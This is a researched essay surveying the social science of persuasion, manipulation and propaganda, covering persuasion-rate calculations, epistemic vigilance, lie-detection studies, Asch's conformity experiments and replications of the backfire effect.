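# How vulnerable human beliefs are to persuasion, manipulation and psychological warfare

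## What persuasion, manipulation and psychological warfare are, and how belief change is measured

Persuasion, manipulation and psychological warfare all use communication to change what people believe, feel or do. Advertisers, politicians, charities and armies do this as part of their work, and friends and relatives do it in everyday life. Scholars have written about it since Aristotle. The central question is how much a message can achieve by itself, without payment or force, and therefore how much damage a hostile sender could do with one.

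According to the older of two competing views of the public, people absorb what the powerful tell them. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two economists, connects this view with the rise of mass advertising and the propaganda campaigns of the early twentieth century. It gives the example of the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in 1922 that citizens in a democracy must form opinions on matters they can never experience directly, which leaves them largely at the mercy of persuaders.

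The rival view is that the public's opinions hardly change. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues followed American voters through presidential campaigns in the 1940s and found that, after months of political messages, most people were surer of their original views and very few had changed party. By 1960 Joseph Klapper had concluded from this and similar research that mass communication reinforces opinions more often than it changes them, and this "minimal effects" view became the consensus for decades. More recently, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued more broadly that people are not gullible.

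More studies have not settled how easily people are persuaded. Druckman's (2022) *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* compares recent conclusions by respected political scientists. One pair of researchers found that politicians can shape opinion merely by announcing a position, while another team found that people mostly stick with their first decision whatever reasons they consider. One study found that campaigns clearly persuade, and another that sizeable campaign effects are very unlikely. Druckman attributes the disagreement to differences in who speaks, who listens, what the topic is and what the researchers count as an outcome. Some of it also comes from the choice of denominator, because the same event can look tiny or large depending on which group of people it is divided by.

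### The terms

A belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that a new housing development will bring jobs. Researchers usually measure it as confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as the development itself. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) describes attitudes as a person's "general evaluations of issues, people or objects".

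A common model, which Druckman illustrates with this same housing case, treats an attitude as a weighted sum of beliefs:

Attitude = v1 × w1 + v2 × w2 + …

Each v is how good or bad the person thinks the thing is in one respect, and each w is how much that respect matters to them, with the weights adding up to 1. If a resident rates the development +6 for the economy and −4 for the environment, and cares about both equally, the attitude is +1, mildly in favour. A message that raises the economic rating to +8 lifts the attitude to +2. Another message might leave the original ratings alone but get the resident thinking mostly about the environment, so that the weights become 0.3 and 0.7. The attitude then falls to −1, and the resident opposes the development without having changed any belief about it. A change in attitude therefore doesn't show that beliefs changed.

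Persuasion means changing a belief, attitude or action through communication that the person is free to reject. Most definitions include this freedom, which rules out bribes and threats. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in their judgement.

*Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend who wants you to come to the pub although you can't afford it. If the friend tells you truthfully that an old classmate will be there, that is persuasion, because you have a reason you can weigh and turn down. If the friend has invented the classmate, it is manipulation. On the definition above, it is also manipulation if the friend implies that only a bad friend would stay at home, because the friend is then relying on your guilt. Muir and colleagues' own example is the guilt version, which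 they say people could read as harmless persuasion, as manipulation or, if the listener felt there was no choice, even as coercion.

Many philosophers distinguish manipulation from persuasion by whether the speaker hides their intentions. In Scientific American's *The line between persuasion and manipulation*, a philosopher asks whether reasons or a mental shortcut change the listener's mind, and considers it worse when the speaker hides the use of the shortcut. Ordinary people seem to see it differently. When Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in Britain to rate 42 techniques of influence, participants rated the persuasive ones as harmless but covert, and the manipulative or coercive ones as harmful and overt. The researchers had predicted the opposite about openness. The result may be because a guilt trip is easy to notice, while charm and humour can go unnoticed. Concealment alone is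 therefore a poor test, so the definition used here relies on deception and the exploitation of weakness.

Propaganda is organised mass communication meant to serve the sender's cause. Psychological warfare is communication used in a conflict to change what an opponent's soldiers or civilians believe, feel or do. Both terms identify a sender and a purpose, without implying that the message is false or that it works. Truthfully informing soldiers by leaflet that they are surrounded is psychological warfare, and it is also persuasion if they remain free to disbelieve it. Edward Bernays, an early practitioner of public relations, defended propaganda in 1928 by arguing that distorted messages are often informative.

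### McGuire's chain of steps

The psychologist William McGuire described the steps by which a message changes what a person does. In his 1969 version, which appears in *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, the person has to be exposed to the message, pay attention to it, understand it, accept it (which McGuire called "yielding"), remember it and act on it. Later versions are longer, including one with thirteen steps. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* sorts a similar list into two stages, receiving the message and yielding to it.

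The model matters here mainly because of the losses. Suppose half the people who reach each step get through it. After six steps the share left is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0156,

or about 1.6 percent. No single step in this chain looks like a failure. If 80 percent got through each step, about 26 percent would act, and even at 90 percent the figure would be only 53. A single weak link also limits all the rest: five steps at 90 percent and one at 5 percent leave about 3 percent. A sender with a superb argument and no audience is in that position, and so is one with a huge audience that doesn't believe a word.

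Campaign planners have used the model to limit their expectations. The team behind VERB, an American campaign to get children exercising, concluded from it that a campaign needs very high exposure to produce a measurable effect on a population, according to *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*. McGuire (1999), in *Developing Effective Persuasion Campaigns*, described the evidence for the impact of mass media as modest. But a propagandist may be quite content with 1.6 percent, which is 160,000 people in a population of ten million.

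The chain has a serious weakness as a description of what goes on in a person's head. Petty and Briñol report that people can learn a message without changing their attitude, and can change their attitude without learning the message. One theory that grew out of this finding holds that people are persuaded more by their own thoughts in response to a message than by its content. Someone may forget every argument in a speech but keep the favourable impression it left. The steps are therefore better read as places where a message can fail than as a route every successful message must take, and the multiplication as an illustration of how losses compound.

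### Experiments and effect sizes

To estimate what a message did, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the message, or a control group, which doesn't. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is an estimate of the message's effect. Without random assignment, a difference between people who saw a message and people who didn't may have other causes. Viewers of a partisan channel agreed with much of it before they started watching, and companies may advertise most when they already expect to sell.

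In a survey experiment, recruited people see a message and then answer questions. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) describes a typical one, which the political scientist Alexander Coppock ran with two colleagues. The treatment group read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5 percent, and the control group read nothing. Both groups then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The readers' ratings were between half a point and a full point higher than the non-readers', both in a sample of about 1,000 Americans from an online labour market and among journalists, lawyers and political staff in Washington.

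To compare that effect with those in other studies, we have to convert it. A seven-point scale has six intervals, so half a point to a point is roughly 8 to 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Differences on that scale are called percentage-point effects, as are differences in the share of people who do something. A rise in turnout from 40 to 44 percent is an effect of four percentage points, although it is a 10 percent increase. A standardised effect is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. Five points is a standardised effect of 0.1 if the standard deviation is 50, as it is for a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, and 0.2 if answers cluster more tightly and the standard deviation is 25. Coppock puts the usual effect of an article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding at about five percentage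 points or a tenth of a standard deviation, so the flat-tax article had a larger effect than usual.

Survey experiments are limited by what communication researchers call "forced exposure". Few of the people in Coppock's study would have read Senator Paul's article if nobody had asked them to, and as *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* notes, attention often comes from the research setting rather than the material. McGuire's chain illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose each link holds for half the people. A survey that secures exposure and attention, and asks its question immediately, tests only comprehension and acceptance, so a quarter of the participants get through. In ordinary life, only 1.6 percent of the same people would complete the full chain with the same message, a sixteenth as many.

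A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives, where they may ignore the message. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green assigned different appeals to vote among 29,380 voters in New Haven, Connecticut, then checked public records to see who had voted instead of relying on what people reported. Door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent. Canvassers reached only 27 percent of the households they were meant to visit, so the 2.4-point increase is an average over a group in which most people never spoke to a canvasser.

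### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey uses a measure that corrects for this. The persuasion rate is the share of people reached, among those not already convinced, whom a message converts:

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here y is the share of a group who act as the sender wants, e is the share exposed to the message, and T and C stand for the treatment and control groups. The term y0 is the share who would act that way without the message. The first fraction scales up the effect to estimate it among the people the message reached. The second excludes those who needed no persuading.

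Suppose 60 percent of the treatment group see an appeal, and so do 20 percent of the control group, since messages leak. In the treatment group 52 percent act, and in the control group 50 percent. Some of that 50 percent acted because of the leak, so y0 must be a little lower. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the correction:

y0 = yC − eC × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) = 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.49

f = 0.02 / 0.40 × 1 / 0.51 = 0.098

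The persuasion rate is about 9.8 percent, although the groups differ by only two percentage points. In a treatment group of 1,000, the appeal reaches 600 people, of whom 306 would not otherwise have acted, and it converts 30 of those 306. In a control group of the same size, it reaches 200 people, of whom 102 would not otherwise have acted, and it converts 10. The experiment measures only the difference between the groups, which is 20 people in 1,000.

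Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The two points are the appeal's effect on the result, which is what a campaign manager may want to know, while the 9.8 percent measures how easily the message moves the people who receive it. The gap can be much wider. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's illustration, a mailing raises turnout by only one point, but it reaches just a tenth of voters, and 80 percent would have voted anyway, so it persuades half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

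Real cases show the same thing. The New Haven canvassing had a persuasion rate of 15.6 percent, while postcards with the same content managed 1.0 percent. For partisan news, using a version of the formula adapted to vote shares, DellaVigna and Gentzkow report:

| News source and election | Difference in vote share (points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | 0.4 | 11.6% |
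| NTV, an independent channel, Russia, 1999 | 2.2 | 10.2% |
| *The Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | 11.2 | 20.0% |

The largest raw effect among the three sources is 28 times the smallest, but the largest persuasion rate is only about twice the smallest, because persuasion rates adjust for the large differences in exposure.

The rate has weaknesses, and they don't all bias it in the same direction. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, divide an audience into people who would act anyway, people whom the message persuades and people it can't persuade. This leaves out contrarians, who would have acted but refuse because of the message. If there are any, they offset some of the people who were persuaded, and the calculated rate is too low.

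Other errors make the estimated persuasion rate too high. The formula assumes that exposure is random and that everyone is equally persuadable, but outside an experiment people choose what to watch, and those who tune in may be unusually easy to persuade. Jun and Lee (2018) showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the common measure does not in general give the persuasion rate of any actual population. The published version adds that the measure often overstates the true rate.

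Researchers often guess how many people a message reached, and the persuasion rate depends on that guess. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, estimates that messages of blame raised the share of people who donate by 0.3 percentage points. The persuasion rate is 0.94 percent if the messages reached everyone they could have reached, and about 9.45 percent if they reached a tenth of them. Persuasion rates also usually measure action rather than belief. A canvasser's visit, for example, may get someone to vote without changing what they believe.

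## How people decide whom and what to believe

In McGuire's chain, a person who has received and understood a message still has to accept it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how readily people do this. John Locke wrote in 1690 that other people's opinions don't make us any more knowledgeable, even when they happen to be true. Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching one to believe what they hear. Psychologists now have a similar debate about whether people routinely check what they hear or believe it unless something alerts them.

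Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people routinely check both the speaker and the claim before accepting what they are told. They call these mental checks epistemic vigilance. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust other pedestrians not to collide with us but also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention if someone looks drunk or aggressive.

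### What listeners check

Listeners can test a claim against what they already believe. Understanding a speaker already requires them to recall a few related beliefs, and Sperber and colleagues suggest that they use those same beliefs to judge whether the claim is true. This check takes little extra effort, but it covers only the beliefs they have recalled. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and you know that medical training takes many years. If Lucy tells you Gil is 22, you have to doubt either her or your belief that he is a doctor, and which you doubt depends on how sure you are of each. Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for revising beliefs, weighs the same two things numerically.

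A speaker who expects disbelief can offer an argument. In another of their examples, Barbara thinks that Steve has a new girlfriend and Andy doubts it, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and he can judge whether a girlfriend would explain them, so he doesn't have to take Barbara's word for it. Arguments therefore let people persuade listeners who don't fully trust them. A clever liar can exploit this, because a listener can weigh only the reasons he hears or remembers. Experiments in which AI systems argue for falsehoods test this weakness.

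Listeners also judge the speaker's competence and interests. Joan may know a great deal about Japanese prints, but a buyer should be wary of her opinion of a print she is selling, because she has a reason to mislead. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who are well-meaning and have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

Adults often use methods that take less effort. In a 2006 experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second. The participants' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. The result shows how quickly people form an impression of a stranger, but not whether the impression is right. When a sender hides their identity, as in a covert influence operation, the listener can't judge the sender's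 competence or interests.

### The evolutionary argument

Sperber and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect vigilance. Listeners want true and useful information, but speakers want to produce some effect on listeners, and a lie may do that better than the truth. If listening did people more harm than good, they would do better to ignore what others told them, speakers would gain nothing by talking, and communication would collapse. Since people talk all the time, listeners must be adjusting their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier extends this reasoning to argue that people are not generally gullible. He calls their vigilance "open" because the mechanisms that protect them from harmful beliefs also let them change their minds when the evidence is good.

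The argument supports less than it may seem to. Suppose a true message is worth b to the listener, a false one costs c, and a share q of all messages are false. Somebody who believes everything still gains on average if

(1 − q) × b > q × c, which means q < b / (b + c)

If believing a falsehood does nine times as much harm as believing a truth does good, a person who believes everything still benefits overall as long as fewer than one message in ten is false. If one message in twenty is false, the listener gains 19 units from the true messages and loses 9 from the false one, a net gain of 10 despite believing every falsehood.

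Communication has survived, so there must be a limit to how much people deceive each other, but this doesn't prove that listeners check what they are told. Speakers might be mostly honest because they share their listeners' interests or worry about their own reputations. Sperber and colleagues reply that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, which leaves fewer situations where a speaker can gain by lying. That is plausible, but establishing it requires evidence about how listeners behave.

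The argument also concerns the small groups in which human communication evolved, where people knew most of the speakers they heard, could compare stories and could shun a liar. Broadcasting and anonymous accounts are too recent for people to have evolved adaptations to them. In the argument, a listener's main protection is being able to stop listening, which works poorly against a stranger who needs to fool each victim only once.

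Sperber and colleagues accept much of this. They call vigilance "short-sighted" where information spreads through a whole population. Agreement among a hundred people is strong evidence if each found the thing out separately, but may be very weak evidence if they all heard it from the same source. Two friends talking may discover that they are both repeating the same third person, but hardly anyone can trace this across a whole society. Stories also change as people pass them on. If each person repeats a story accurately nine times in ten, the chance that it survives five retellings intact is about 59 percent. Sperber and colleagues conclude that individual vigilance doesn't stop mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from taking over whole populations. They think institutions such as courts, scientific peer review and professional certification can filter information better. This is a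 large concession, because propaganda works on the scale where they expect vigilance to fail.

### Whether understanding begins with belief

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed nearly the opposite of vigilance, that people automatically accept whatever they understand and need a second, effortful step to reject it. In a 1990 experiment, he and his colleagues told participants they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them while they were taking in that word. When tested later, participants tended to remember false statements as true if they had been distracted, which Gilbert took as support for his view. He credited the idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes' view that people can understand a claim first and then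 decide whether to believe it.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tried this with something more serious. Participants read about a crime, with some statements labelled as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Some of them also had to look out for the digit 5 among numbers crawling across the screen. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the average sentences:

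| Participants | False statements made the crime look worse | False statements excused the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |
| Not distracted | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

Both groups saw the same labels, but for the distracted readers, false information nearly doubled the sentence.

Sperber and colleagues object that the Hopi sentences gave participants no reason to be vigilant, because they could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, participants mistook false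 ones for true more often than true ones for false, as Gilbert would predict, but the pattern reversed when they were implausible. That reversal is hard to explain if people begin by accepting everything they understand.

The irrelevance objection doesn't work for the crime reports, because whether an accusation is true matters to the punishment. But guessing may explain that result. A distracted reader who has missed or forgotten the label could reasonably assume that a statement from a crime report is probably true. Later experiments that separated people's memory of the labels from their guesses favoured Descartes' account. *Belief*, a recent philosophical paper, still defends Gilbert on the grounds that people draw inferences from information they took in while distracted, as they would from a real belief, but people can also draw inferences from a guess.

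The sentencing result is worth taking seriously even if Gilbert is wrong that people believe everything at first, because a busy reader can miss the sign that a statement is false and then act on the statement.

### How well people detect lies

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, communication researcher Timothy Levine says that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then the possibility of deception doesn't come to mind. Levine first thought of this readiness to believe as lazy thinking, but came to see it as useful, because communication couldn't function without it and most people are honest most of the time. The drawback is that people believe an occasional lie.

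The triggers in Levine's theory include a motive to lie, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts and a warning from somebody else. Epistemic vigilance involves much the same considerations, but the two theories differ over what happens before the trigger. Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognise a reason for suspicion if they weren't already being vigilant. They suggest that listeners assess whether to trust a speaker while working out what the speaker means, and that this assessment is usually too faint to notice.

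Studies of lie detection seem to support Levine's view. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, 41 participants each judged 16 messages of just under a minute from 16 strangers. Across the studies, people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

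Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other supposed experts were no better than anyone else at detecting lies when both groups judged the same messages. People who could only see the speaker were right 50.5 percent of the time, against 53 percent for those who could only hear the speaker. Speakers with a special incentive to be believed appeared less honest, so a nervous witness may seem dishonest even when telling the truth.

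Suppose people with this level of skill hear 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. They catch 47 of the lies but also wrongly reject 351 of the 900 true statements. Only about one in eight of their accusations is correct, and they judge about 60 percent of the statements correctly. Someone who believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time. When most speakers are honest and lies do little harm, Levine's default of believing people works better than trying to read their faces. If one of the lies could cost a listener their savings, the share of correct judgments is no longer a good way to choose between the two.

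These experiments test only part of what people do outside the laboratory. The participants usually knew nothing about the speaker and could not check the facts, so they could not use much of the vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe. Sperber and colleagues also accept that people are bad at spotting lies from behaviour. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined the results of many studies, found that this is mainly because liars behave too much like people telling the truth, not because people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also doubts that particular behaviours reveal lies.

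*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reports that people detect deception better when they know the situation or have background information, but that most everyday deceptions go undiscovered. Many everyday lies are polite and trivial, so listeners may have no reason to look into them. Knowing the speaker for a long time seems to help little, since Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy among people who know each other well is also within a few points of 50 percent.

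Laboratory studies may also make people look more vigilant than they are, because asking "Is this person lying?" prompts them to consider the possibility. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a defence of truth-default theory, says that people detect almost no lies in real time when nobody raises the question.

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, argues instead that people lean towards believing because they make an informed guess. When a speaker's behaviour gives them few clues, they rely on what they know about the situation, and in most situations people tell the truth. If so, they should lean towards disbelief when they expect lies. In an experiment, participants who were told that most speakers would lie did so, but the expectation mattered less when they had better clues. Such adjustable trust fits a theory of vigilance better than a fixed habit of belief would.

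### Asch's conformity experiments

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are often cited as evidence that people will believe anything if enough others say it. Asch asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but all except one of the students were accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 rounds the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants in Asch's 1956 report gave wrong answers on about 37 percent of those 12 rounds, while people who judged the lines without this pressure were wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

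The group had a large effect, but participants still contradicted it nearly two-thirds of the time. About three quarters of them went along with it at least once, but only around one in twenty did so every time.

People who give a wrong answer in front of a group don't necessarily believe it. Some participants told Asch afterwards that they had decided their own eyes must be at fault, while others had known the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. Participants made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately. Having one ally who gave correct answers also cut their error rate to about a quarter of what it had been.

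Doubting your own eyes in Asch's experiment isn't especially gullible. When several people with normal eyesight agree that you are wrong about a line, you usually are. Asch got around this check by making coordinated answers look independent, as does someone who runs a hundred fake accounts. Even so, Sperber and colleagues report that most three-year-olds in an adapted version of the experiment trusted what they saw over what the adults told them.

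### False beliefs that people profess but seldom act on

Mercier argues that even careful people can hold strange beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, because many of these beliefs have little connection with the rest of their lives. Flat-earthers keep the idea separate from everything else they do, according to UnHerd, an online magazine that interviewed him. People risk little by being wrong about such beliefs, so they have little reason to check them.

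*Epistemic Vigilance* suggests how odd beliefs take hold. A follower may hear a revered teacher say something that conflicts with everything the follower knows. Rejecting it would mean doubting the teacher, so the follower accepts that it must be true in some sense the teacher understands better. The belief may also matter mainly because of who shares it. An odd claim can mark group membership better than a sensible one, since outsiders are unlikely to adopt it.

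"Pizzagate", the 2016 rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring, fits this account quite well. Many people repeated the story, and almost none of them acted as they surely would have if they had thought children were being held in a nearby restaurant. But that December one man walked in with a rifle to free the children, and fired it.

Mercier's account is weakest on false beliefs that people act on. Patients take quack remedies, sometimes in place of treatment that works, and investors hand their savings to swindlers. Mercier explains cases such as quack medicine as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. That may be right, but the theory risks accommodating any outcome, because it can say that people who don't act on a falsehood never really believed it and attribute the remaining cases to bugs. To be testable, it has to predict in advance which falsehoods people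 will act on.

Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group whose members are sincere and often sympathetic, but who don't welcome dissenters and are wary even of a neutral observer at their meetings. They seem to have stopped checking the beliefs that matter most to them.

A reviewer on the website Traditions of Conflict agrees with Mercier that writers have greatly exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts his further claim that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful. Mercier can support that claim with campaign experiments in which mass persuasion had little effect, but these are weak evidence about fraud, because a swindler can approach thousands of people and make a living from the few who believe him.

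## What people do with evidence against their beliefs

Epistemic vigilance includes checking a claim against what one already believes, so people may dismiss good evidence because it contradicts a mistaken belief. Some researchers have argued that such evidence can strengthen the mistaken belief. In the 1940s Lazarsfeld and colleagues noticed a few "boomerangs" among the voters they studied, people who resented a message and moved the other way. In 1956 Leon Festinger and two colleagues, who had studied a cult after its predicted doomsday failed to arrive, wrote that committed believers often become more convinced after a clear refutation. If most people reacted this way, propagandists would struggle to convert opponents, but evidence would also fail to correct false beliefs among the propagandists' followers.

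### The death-penalty experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested how people with strong opinions treat mixed evidence. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

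The students also read criticisms of each study, then rated it from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, give the average ratings:

| Finding of the study | Supporters: how well conducted | Supporters: how convincing | Opponents: how well conducted | Opponents: how convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | 1.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
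| It does not deter murder | −1.6 | −1.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side rated the study that agreed with it more highly. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. The name is slightly misleading, because it refers to how people rate evidence, not how much the evidence changes their beliefs.

The researchers also asked the students how their views had changed. After reading everything, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it, so the same mixed evidence had apparently pushed the two sides apart. But when students had seen only a study's result, both sides reported moving towards that result, and the two results together moved supporters only 0.6 points in favour and opponents 0.5 points against. Most of the reported divergence came after they read the details and criticisms, which gave them something to find fault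 with.

### Motivated reasoning and the backfire effect

The psychologist Ziva Kunda offered a general explanation for results like these in a 1990 essay, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Researchers usually distinguish a wish to get the right answer from a wish to get a particular answer. In Kunda's account, people reach the answer they want through ordinary thinking, but the wish affects which ways of thinking they use. A coffee drinker might look for flaws in a study linking coffee to heart disease but not in one that found coffee harmless.

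Motivated reasoning could make people resist a correction. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) thought it could also make the correction backfire, because people who argue hard enough against unwelcome news may end up with more reasons for their old belief than they had before. In 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article that quoted a speech in which President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students' version also described the official Duelfer Report, which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them.

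Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read the article without the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64 percent of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22 percent without the correction and 13 percent with it.

Nyhan and Reifler argue that distrust of the press can't easily explain this. If conservatives had ignored the correction because they distrusted the article, they would have answered like the conservatives who never saw it.

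The experiment included only 33 conservatives, however, so if the two groups were about equal in size, the doubling comes down to about five people. The question was also complicated. It asked whether Iraq had had weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them before American troops arrived. A reader who was already sure about the weapons might well have concluded, on learning that nobody had found any, that Saddam had hidden them.

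The paper that reported the famous backfire on Iraq's weapons also reports the opposite result. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with a shorter article and a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. They suggest that conservatives may have followed the Bush administration, which had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war. The simpler question may also have contributed. They did report another backfire, on the claim that tax cuts raise government revenue.

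### Attempts to find the backfire effect again

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) looked for backfire on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where corrections should be most likely to backfire. None did. Guess and Coppock describe an earlier stage of this work in which one of 36 tests showed a backfire. That is about as many as chance would produce, since roughly one in 40 corrections that have no effect will appear to backfire in a conventional significance test.

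*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why some studies find backfires and others don't. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, even if nothing has happened in between. Someone who rates their belief in a claim 3 out of 10 today may rate it 5 in three weeks. If they saw a correction in between, a researcher could mistake the increase for a backfire.

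To measure how often this happens, the researchers had people rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rate them again three weeks later. Some participants read a correction after each first rating, and the others did not. In the first experiment, with 388 people, those who read no corrections raised their rating of a typical claim by two points or more 24 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for those who read corrections. The corrections had roughly halved the number of increases, but a researcher who looked only at the corrected group would have counted that 13 percent as backfires.

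The claims that produced the most apparent backfires were mostly ones on which people's answers were unstable even without a correction, such as the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. Across the 21 claims, the stability of answers correlated with the rate of apparent backfires at −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in a second one with 532 people. Apparent backfires were no more common for claims that people considered important or for claims that they believed strongly, although the usual theory predicts that they would be.

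Unstable answers alone can't explain the Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler compared the readers who saw a correction with a control group whose answers would have been just as unstable. But unstable answers from 33 people can easily produce a large difference by chance. Swire-Thompson and two colleagues had earlier reviewed 31 studies and found that 81 percent of reported backfires came from single-question measures, which are usually less stable than measures that combine several questions.

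The case against backfire isn't complete. Guess and Coppock mention a 2014 experiment in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to be vaccinated, and a repeat in 2015 found the same. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, which can change even if they accept the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also recruited ordinary online participants rather than devoted conspiracy theorists, though experiments have since had AI systems argue with people who believe conspiracy theories. Corrections may also fail without backfiring, for instance because people forget them.

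### Repeating the death-penalty experiment

Guess and Coppock repeated the death-penalty experiment online, using the original materials with updated dates and graphs. Like the Stanford students, the 118 people who read one study on each side preferred the study that agreed with them and reported moving further towards their own side, supporters by 2.6 points and opponents by 3.1.

Guess and Coppock accept these results but not what Lord and colleagues concluded from them. Everyone in the original experiment read the same mixed evidence, so it had no control group. It also asked people to report how their own views had changed, and someone who has just spent half an hour criticising the other side's study may feel more certain without having changed position. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in self-reports. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that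 measured opinions before and after people read the evidence has found it. A few individuals may still polarise, since *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 retest by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, describes polarisation as real but infrequent.

Guess and Coppock therefore also randomly varied the evidence. Of the 686 people in their version, some read two studies finding that the death penalty deters crime, some read two finding the opposite, and others read various mixtures, including inconclusive studies. Reading two favourable studies instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

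Their attitudes to the death penalty changed less evenly, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Opponents may have changed less for reasons other than resistance to the evidence. Someone who thinks executions are immoral can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them. Opponents were also already close to the bottom of the scale, so unfavourable studies could hardly lower their support.

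Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on two other issues. In one, 1,169 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. The table shows how watching two videos on the same side changed the minimum wage they wanted, compared with watching one on each side:

| Earlier view of a higher minimum wage | Two videos in favour | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
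| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

Supporters changed their views more than any other group when they heard the case against their own position. The other experiment surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and evidence barely changed most of their answers. But a graph linking strict gun laws with more shootings reduced support for stricter laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who favoured them.

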